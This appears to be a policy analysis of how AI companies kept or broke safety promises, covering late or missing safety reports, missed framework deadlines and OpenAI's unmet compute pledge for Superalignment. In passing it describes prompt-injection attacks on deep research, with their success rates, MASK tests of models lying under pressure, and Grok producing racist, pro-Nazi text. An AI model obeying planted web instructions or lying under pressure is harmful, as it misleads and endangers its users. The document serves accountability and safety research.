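Anthropic did not invoke the 2024 footnote to justify its 2026 rewrite. GovAI notes that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and invoked the footnote later, but that this would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. In July 2026, Anthropic repeated that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

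Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the company's current policy, bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims about the company's own models, safeguards and analysis. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. These are arguments that the risk is low in itself, rather than low compared with the risk from rivals.

### Would a pause by one company help?

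The defence of Anthropic's rewrite depends on the claim that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Gan's race model only partly supports the claim, because a lab that slows down alone in the model still achieves something.

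Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's broader strategy in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he pointed to costly decisions such as holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. For now, it hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its precautions. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies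 then almost always become more interested in those practices. A leading company has more of this influence, though Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

This theory is hard to reconcile with the marginal-risk argument. Kaplan told TIME that if others were going ahead anyway, Anthropic would not be "contributing any additional risk". But if rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, they may also copy its retreats, as the three companies did in the invented example. GovAI feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

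Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the pledge, but still considered this a broken promise. Mowshowitz expected "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for stricter AI regulation, mocked the company for asking people to trust its safety promises in 2024 and then saying "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026.

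They object partly to how Anthropic had used the pledge. Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Thomas, who supported the rewrite, agreed that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgment. Critics and recruits may have trusted Anthropic more as a result, in which case the company benefited from the pledge without ever having to pause.

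Another objection starts from the premise that no company can solve the problem alone. GovAI argued that if competition prevents Anthropic from being careful, the company should push harder for rules that bind everyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) similarly argued that people who choose to build superintelligence have a duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that they say force them to build it.

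Anthropic has since done more of this. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and limits on how fast companies develop the most advanced AI. But the company's lobbying has drawn criticism. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

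Mowshowitz had also promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. In November, Anthropic put off training its next major model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Nothing in Anthropic's policy appears to have required the delay.

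## Models released before or without a safety report

A company can weaken a promise without rewriting its policy by releasing a model and publishing the safety report weeks later, or never. Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI released models without a report, and Meta published a report with little in it.

To defend these gaps, Google called its model "experimental", while OpenAI called one product a "limited release" and said that another was "not a frontier model". The joint promises left room for such labels. At Seoul, the companies promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but they set no deadline, and the promise covers only "frontier AI". The text published by the UK government defines this as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It does not define deployment or mention trial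 versions, so each company decides when a model counts as released.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model without publishing safety results. It advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days, according to TIME, Google had extended access to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It explained on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

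On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it, and that it would publish a model card when it launched the finished product. That policy fits poorly with a model Google had just given to everyone, though it would be sensible for a trial with a few thousand volunteers.

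Google had still not published a card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared the release with Google's promises in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Besides the White House and Seoul commitments, they cited the G7's October 2023 code of conduct, under which Google had also promised to report what its advanced systems could and could not do. The passage they quoted from that code set no deadline either.

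Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Much of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers training data, hardware and benchmark scores. On safety, it gives five automated scores, each only as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model broke Google's content rules in text 3.6 percentage points less often, but the card does not give the actual rate. Google named excessive refusals and a "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations. It said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework before release, but gave no results and said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

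*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the model card "meager". Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, and perhaps still had not. Bankston said Google might instead have finished them but now had a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model.

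Google added the missing results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deception. The model reached none of Google's capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", but it reached an early-warning line for one of them, which describes a model that cuts the cost of a major cyberattack to a tenth or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set of hacking tests, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, and said it was responding by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

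For the first month, anyone could use a model capable enough to cross a warning line, and the public had no way to know it.

Google may not have known either. It sets each warning line well below the critical level. If a model stays below the line, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had therefore given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. The method resembles the buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024. It gave the right answer this time, but it depends on models improving gradually. Google says it also tests after "exceptional capability jumps", and it was advertising 2.5 Pro as clearly ahead of all its rivals' models.

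Google's documents do not show whether it finished the dangerous-capability tests by 25 March. In the April card, Google said it ran its evaluations "prior to release", which could mean before the experimental release in March or before the release of the "preview" version that the card describes. Google removed those words from the same sentence in the May card, perhaps only because the card now covered two versions of the model.

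Google also recalculated the safety scores in May, using improved tests. For the model it had released in March, the improvement on text grew from 3.6 to 7.0 points, while the improvement on images shrank from 4.2 to 0.8. Changes this large are a reasonable case for taking some time over a report, but they also show that readers could have learned little from the first card.

Google's longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June and covered the whole model family. Google said it would publish a full report only "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions fine-tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini* entry notes that Google's documentation for 2.5 Pro still gave no absolute figures for how often the model broke its content rules.

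### The lawmakers' letter and the UK AI Security Institute

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories called the late report a "failure to honour" the commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test each model, with the dates of testing.

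Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. In April it had called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Whether Google was right depends on which commitment is being considered.

The promise to report capabilities and limitations set no deadline, so Google kept it by publishing a model card after 22 days. A card published after two years would also have kept it, but most people who heard the promise can't have understood it that way. They would have expected the report while it could still help them decide whether to use the model. There is a case for a short grace period, because a launch-day deadline could rush the tests. If the companies had agreed on 30 days, Google's first card would have met the deadline, but its results on dangerous capabilities would have been four days late.

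The first numbered commitment in the Seoul text is to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of this commitment because its first model card came so late and did not mention outside tests. In April, Google said it had tested the model internally before release. In August, it told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, only after its 25 March release.

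That does not break the wording either. "As appropriate" leaves the choice to Google, and the only government the text specifies is the company's home government, which for Google is the US government. But late access removes much of the benefit of an outside test. If the institute finds a serious flaw before a release, the company can fix it before anyone exploits it. Google already knew how to arrange such a test, because it had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate.

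The institute had struggled to get early access long before Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The industry as a whole was therefore not retreating from a firmly established practice in 2025.

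Google's defence is weakest on the eighth commitment, which is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Its updated card mentioned outside testers without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in later reports up to June. In August, about five months after the release, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

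Even if the eighth commitment asks only for a general account of how a company works with outsiders, Google had promised to explain that work and then left a direct question about it unanswered for months. It is fair to call this a breach, though the information eventually came out.

The lawmakers complained that Google had not kept its own word, and rivals' worse records do not answer that complaint. But their letter does not show which company behaved worst. By August, Google had published far more about Gemini 2.5 Pro than Meta had about Llama 4, and OpenAI had said it would publish no report on GPT-4.1. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby, as DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

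### Deep research

OpenAI had postponed a safety report in a more orderly way in February. On 2 February 2025 it launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for up to half an hour and then writes a report on what it found, for Pro subscribers (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). The next day OpenAI added a note to the announcement, saying that it had tested the underlying model, an early version of o3, and rated it medium risk, which was low enough for release. The note also said that OpenAI would publish a system card when it extended the "limited release" to Plus subscribers.

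OpenAI did both on 25 February, 23 days after the launch by its own dates and 22 by TIME's count. Users had known since the second day how OpenAI rated the risk and when to expect the rest.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) was also thorough. It describes, for example, tests of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions on a web page hoping that the model will obey them instead of the user. The most successful attack, which involved images, worked in 18.5 per cent of trials before OpenAI added safeguards and 2.6 per cent afterwards. This information would have been useful to Pro subscribers three weeks earlier, because deep research mainly reads web pages written by strangers.

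OpenAI wrote that it had tested the product rigorously before launch and had then tested some risks further before widening access. Its first customers were therefore using the product while some testing was still under way. That is defensible if the first group is small and knows that testing is continuing. OpenAI did not say how many Pro subscribers it had, and on the fourth day it extended the release to those in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

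OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" two days after it published the deep research card, and it published GPT-4.5's system card the same day as the model. Labelling a release as a trial therefore does not have to delay its safety report, and OpenAI could evidently finish a card in time for a launch when it planned to.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said that it would not publish a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Calling a release "experimental" or "limited" only postpones a report, but this argument rules one out permanently because it depends on how the model ranks against others.

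The benchmarks support OpenAI's description. In the comparison in Google's May card, GPT-4.1 scored 66 per cent on a set of hard science questions, against 83 per cent for o3 and 84 per cent for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a test of repairing real software, GPT-4.1 scored 55 per cent, o3 69 per cent and Gemini 64 per cent. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, but Gemini was already public.

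GPT-4.1 probably fell outside both the Seoul definition of frontier AI and the scope of the White House commitments, so OpenAI does not seem to have broken either promise. In its own Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote the day after releasing GPT-4.1, the company promises test results only for "major deployments".

The missing report still mattered because OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than the older GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded the level of risk that would have prevented GPT-4o's release.

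OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* concluded that neither model reached High in any of OpenAI's three tracked categories. This offers some indirect reassurance about GPT-4.1, which does worse on most benchmarks and so would probably not reach High either. But the reasoning does not extend to persuasion, which OpenAI had stopped rating that same week. It also does not extend to jailbreak resistance, because a weaker model can be easier to manipulate.

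Requiring reports only for the most advanced models also lets a company release a model without one once a better model exists, even if the released model is more dangerous than any that needed a report a year earlier. A fixed capability threshold avoids this, because a model that could help someone make a weapon would need a report however many better models existed.

### Grok 4 and Llama 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no model card and no trial label to excuse the lack of one. The programmer Willison (2025) noticed this the next day, while writing about an episode in which the Grok chatbot had produced racist and pro-Nazi text. xAI had attributed the episode to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, doubted that such a change could push other companies' models so far. A safety report might have helped to settle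 that point.

Eight days after releasing Grok 4, xAI had still not published a safety report. Writing that day in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) contrasted the missing report with Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI.

The publication date of Grok 4's model card is slightly uncertain. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the model's release, but TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had not yet released any safety report for Grok 4. TIME may have overlooked the card, or xAI may have put it online some days after the printed date. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes the card as xAI's first and reports that it came out together with the company's safety framework. The best estimate of the gap is therefore about six weeks. Because this was xAI's first model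 card, earlier Grok models had also come out without one.

Customers had reason to want the information. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its cloud service, ran its own safety tests on the model. On its *Grok 4* page, Microsoft warns that the model was "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered through the service. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It was also among the most capable models of its time, so a high rank on general benchmarks does not guarantee good safety results.

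Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and had published a safety report by 9 April, when critics were already faulting the report for its brevity and lack of detail. Kahn and Nolan judged it similar in length and detail to Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which included no results on dangerous capabilities. A report this short on detail gives outsiders little to check.

A safety report with little detail is also harder to remedy when anyone can download the model, as with Llama 4. When Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a warning threshold, it could add safeguards on its own servers for every user at once. Meta cannot change or withdraw copies of Llama 4 that people have already downloaded, so safety information was most useful before the release.

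### Haste, loose definitions or neglect

| Model | Released (2025) | Report published (2025) | Days between | Reason given for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February | 23 | "Limited release" |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February | 27 February | 0 | No gap |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), first card | 25 March | 16 April | 22 | "Experimental" release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), dangerous-capability results | 25 March | 28 April | 34 | "Experimental" release |
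| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | By 9 April | 4 at most | No reason needed |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None planned | No report | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | About 20 August | About 42 | None known |

Publishing a safety report should be one of the easiest promises to keep. Once a company has finished its tests, writing them up delays a release by a few days at most. This makes *d* in the earlier calculation of when a promise holds so small that even intense competition gives the company little reason to break the promise. A late report therefore suggests that the company had not finished its tests, did not consider publication important, or disliked the results. Competition is a strong explanation only in the first case, where keeping the promise would have meant waiting weeks.

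A loose definition of release best explains why deep research launched before its safety report. OpenAI announced its rule the day after the launch and kept to it. The company also acted with some haste, as it continued testing after the first customers had access, but it had already rated the model's most serious risks.

Google's definition explains why there was no card on 25 March, but not why there was still none after Google had given the model to all its free users, a much wider release than the limited one Doshi described. Haste is a better explanation for that. The post about getting the model to people "asap" supports it, as does the decision to involve the UK institute only afterwards, because an outside test before release takes time. It would help to know when Google finished its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Either it had the results by 25 March and withheld them for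 a month, when publishing them would have taken almost no effort, or it released its most capable model on the strength of tests of an older one.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be quicker and to be first had become more prevalent, and Bankston described a "race to the bottom". Competition is a plausible explanation for Google's haste, since the company advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over rivals, but there is no direct evidence that Google would have waited if its competitors had.

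OpenAI deliberately released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because a loose definition of a frontier model let it avoid the work without breaking a promise. It had to finish the system card for o3 and o4-mini the same week, and a shortage of staff could have explained a delay, but OpenAI did not plan to publish a report later.

Neglect is the most likely explanation for Grok 4's release without a safety report. xAI had never published a model card, although it had signed the Seoul commitments more than a year earlier. If it had only rushed this launch, it would have published cards for earlier models. Race pressure may have contributed indirectly, if xAI assigned staff to catching up with larger rivals and postponed reporting. It is hard to say why Meta's card contained so little, because haste and indifference would produce much the same document.

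Politics is another possible cause. Nolan and Kahn noted that the Trump administration favoured lighter regulation of AI, and that Vice President JD Vance had argued in Paris for putting growth before safety. In Britain, Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation. Companies may have concluded that neither government would object to a late report. This can only be part of the explanation, because OpenAI published detailed cards for deep research, GPT-4.5 and o3 that spring under the same governments.

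### Reporting since late 2025

OpenAI has since published system cards for models that it could have exempted by the argument it used for GPT-4.1. In November 2025 it issued the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) for an update to GPT-5. The addendum says that the safeguards are largely the same as those in the GPT-5 card, so OpenAI did not have to describe them all again. OpenAI could have documented GPT-4.1 with little effort in a similar addendum to the GPT-4o card.

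The practice continued in 2026, when OpenAI was no longer reserving its system cards for its most capable models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, covers subjects including forbidden content, conversations about mental health, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), dated 8 July, documents two voice models, one of them built for non-paying users.

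xAI also became more regular. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 17 November 2025, the day xAI released the model, and says that the company tested it before deployment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, assesses malicious use and loss of control. It also reports tests of the model's abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

Part of the reason is probably legal. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and two days earlier xAI (2025) had updated its safety framework to state that it complied with the law. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, a deadline that the voluntary promises lacked. The law defines such a model by the computing power used to train it, so a company cannot avoid the duty by pointing to a better model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Access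 given mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment. A company might claim this exception for an "experimental" release, but it would be hard to argue that hundreds of millions of ordinary users were given access mainly for evaluation.

OpenAI and xAI had begun to document smaller updates before the law took effect, so the law cannot fully explain the change. Both companies may have been preparing for it, since California had adopted it in September 2025. Criticism of the earlier gaps may also have made them less willing to release updates without documentation.

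A card published promptly may still not focus on safety. In its 2026 card for Grok 4.20, xAI set out to "assess the safety profile" of the model. The company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, says the "primary purpose" of its Grok 4.5 card, also from 2026, is to detail the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations, so that readers know where it is most useful. The company adds that it does not restrict any legitimate use of the model.

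## Dates and quantities that were promised and not met

Outsiders can often check a promise that includes a date or a number, so whether it was kept is less open to dispute than whether a safety report was late, which can depend on when a model counts as released. AI companies promised to publish frameworks by a particular summit, xAI promised to finish a draft by a specific day, and OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to one kind of research. Anthropic also had a reported timetable for filling seats on its board.

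Some promises took far more resources to keep than others, which helps in judging whether competition was to blame for the missed ones. A few people can write a safety framework in a few weeks while the company keeps training its models. Computing power is scarce, so a safety team's chips have to be taken from another project. Competitive pressure should therefore lead companies to break a promise of computing power sooner than a promise to write a framework.

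### The Paris deadline

Under the Seoul text released by the UK government, the frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. MLex reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed three days before the summit opened.

The twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 leave eight of the twenty signatories without one. Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks and recorded when each first appeared:

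| First published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | Naver (17 June), Magic (2 July) |
| The week before the Paris summit | Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February) |
| During the Paris summit | xAI (10 February, draft only), Cohere (probably 11 February) |
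| After the Paris summit | Nvidia (17 February 2025) |
| Nothing by September 2026 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had promised something they had already done, so meeting the deadline is weak evidence of how they treat deadlines. The deadline was a better test of the other thirteen original signatories. By the end of the summit, six of them had published a framework, xAI had published a draft, and six had published nothing. Nvidia was six days late, which is understandable because it had signed only ten days earlier.

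Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published their documents within nine days of one another, after having more than eight months to do so. They apparently finished them because a public event was approaching.

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, graded the original sixteen companies shortly after the summit and found that ten had not kept every part of the promise. Meta was among the ten although it had published a week early, so the graders evidently looked at content as well as dates. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the same results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short.

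The companies each promised a framework "focused on severe risks", but some of the frameworks counted as published only loosely match that description. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver or Nvidia, though the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways.

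Zhu still counted twelve developers on the list in September 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and had urged Mistral to publish a full one. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and outside experts do its grading. On safety frameworks, they gave Zhipu a D-, largely because of the Chinese regulations the company works under, and gave xAI, which has a framework, a D.

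All eight companies signed a text that asked for a framework by a fixed date. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, so a company without a model that advanced could argue that it had nothing to report. But Naver, G42 and Cohere published frameworks without leading the field either, and a company that thought the promise did not apply to it could have published an explanation.

Neglect explains these gaps better than race pressure does. The companies with the most capable models had their frameworks first. A framework could later force a company to hold back a model, but each company sets its own thresholds and can avoid that. The organisers of the Paris summit also made neglect easy. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, notes that the summit programme left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks. In the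 earlier calculation of when a promise holds, this made *k*, the harm a company suffers by breaking its word, very small, so a company may decide that keeping its promise isn't worth even a trivial effort.

### xAI's missed date and its revisions

xAI published its draft on the day the Paris summit opened. It ran to eight pages, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Critics complained that it contained no specific measures for reducing risk and applied only to models that were not yet in development, as the financial news site TipRanks reported. The draft therefore placed no limits on any model xAI already had or was building.

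xAI promised a final version within three months, which made the deadline 10 May 2025. It missed that date, and The Midas Project noticed. It still had no final framework on 9 July, when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. The final text is dated 20 August, 102 days after xAI's own deadline and more than six months after the one it had accepted at Seoul.

The wait did produce a better document. xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) covered the models the company was already offering to the public. It named five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting round controls on the supply of materials, and described filters that stop xAI's models from helping with them. It also required a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the forbidden questions in a test before xAI deploys it. xAI developed the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This work may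 explain some of the delay.

The limit for loss of control is much weaker. xAI used MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model passes if it is dishonest less than half the time. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. xAI set no numerical limit for cyberattacks. It relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, on the grounds that outside assessors had found the models less capable than a human professional.

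Much of the rest of xAI's framework is optional. xAI listed benchmarks it "may" use, information it "may" publish and steps it "may" take in an emergency, including shutting a system down. METR counts the framework among the nine that contain conditions for halting a release, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that linked a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

xAI also weakened a promise between the draft and the final text. In February it had committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In August it wrote that it continually evaluates how well those safeguards resist attack, without committing to let outsiders do the testing. It mentioned external red teams in a passage about disclosure, where it said it "may" give them unredacted versions of what it publishes. xAI had used outside assessors to measure its models' hacking abilities, but measuring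 what a model can do is different from checking whether its safeguards hold.

xAI never explained the change. Zhu, who traced the wording from version to version, found no account from xAI of this or any later revision. On this evidence xAI has not kept its Seoul promise to explain such changes publicly.

In December 2025 xAI renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. In the version dated 30 June 2026, it removed the MASK limit and wrote instead that it judges whether each risk is acceptable, allowing for a margin of security. The old limit was so lenient that removing it may have done no harm, but xAI did not replace it with another number. By then California's Senate Bill 53 required large developers to justify material changes, so if Zhu's search missed nothing, xAI may have broken the law as well as its own commitment.

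The missed date and the weakened promise probably have different causes. Finishing a nine-page document would not have slowed Grok 4, so the missed date suggests neglect or a shortage of staff. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Competition or indifference may explain that shortage, as with Grok 4's missing report.

External testing of safeguards is a greater burden because testers need time with a model before its release, so pressure to keep up with competitors is a more plausible reason for weakening that promise. Alternatively, xAI may never have arranged the tests and may have rewritten the promise to match what it was doing. xAI gave no reason, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

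### The Trust's seats on Anthropic's board

In May 2024, TIME reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by that November. It cited Anthropic's general counsel and the company's incorporation documents. The date mattered because the trustees influence the company's safety policy mainly through the directors they choose.

On 22 May 2025, six months after the reported date, Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Obsolete asked the company about this and had received no answer by publication. The empty fifth seat shows that the plan was incomplete, but not how many of the other four directors the Trust had chosen. Anthropic had meanwhile adopted versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its policy, including the looser standard for insiders, and outsiders could not tell whether a majority chosen by the Trust had approved them.

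This is a weaker case of a broken promise than xAI's. TIME was reporting a timetable, and a right to appoint directors from November would not have obliged the Trust to appoint them by then. If the Trust already had the right and was slow to use it, the trustees were more responsible for the delay than the company was.

Competition does not obviously explain the delay either. Appointing a director requires no chips and few staff, and it does not hold up any releases. Executives might fear that directors chosen by the Trust would slow the company down later, but there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic obstructed an appointment. Outsiders could not distinguish obstruction from a slow search for the right person.

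### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company said it had no solution and hoped to find one within four years. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The remaining staff, about 25 people, were reassigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published research, including experiments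 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented its more ambitious work.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike said much the same under his own name. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that The New Yorker had since put the team's share of compute at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

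Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it had promised, and the wording left that unclear in three ways.

OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If its computing power doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), that amount would be a tenth of the total by July 2024 and a fortieth by July 2026.

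The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure would fit the last of these, in which case OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team and still has until July 2027 to provide the rest. That schedule would be odd, because OpenAI wanted to solve the problem within the same four years, and the researchers would get most of their chips when they had the least time left to use them.

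OpenAI did not clearly say who would get the computing power. It tied the pledge to the launch of the new team, but also said it expected many teams to contribute.

OpenAI relied on this last ambiguity in its reply to a group of US senators. It had not responded to Kahn in May 2024. That July, the senators sent a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asking whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power was going to safety research. OpenAI replied within two weeks that the commitment had always been meant for safety work across the company, that it ran over several years, and that the company was still upholding it. It gave no figure for the computing power it had already allocated.

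The reply is partly fair, because the announcement did mention other teams. But the pledge was for controlling superintelligent AI, while the reply referred more broadly to "AI safety", which could include the everyday work of making ChatGPT refuse harmful requests. The reply also does not explain why executives turned down requests from the team OpenAI had set up to lead the research. OpenAI may still meet the literal terms by July 2027, but it did not give the Superalignment team what most readers of the announcement would have expected.

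Of all the promises with a date or a number, OpenAI's commitment of computing power to safety research best fits the explanation that competition led companies to miss their targets. The commitment cost OpenAI whatever the chips could have earned elsewhere. Competition raises that cost, because a rival may win the customers those chips would have served or finish a comparable model first. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

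Chips would be scarce even at a company with no rivals, because researchers almost always want more than are available. The pledge also gave OpenAI a reason to wait, because it promised a fixed quantity of computing power, which would be a smaller share of a growing supply each year. Internal politics mattered too. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

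If that source is right, the boardroom dispute cannot have caused the shortage, and competition for chips is the more likely explanation. If the other five are right, the team might have kept more of its share under a leader Altman trusted, even if OpenAI was racing just as hard. Race pressure probably contributed in either case, but the evidence is indirect because Kahn's sources described which executives were involved in refusing the requests but not what OpenAI did with the chips instead.

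## What counts across companies show

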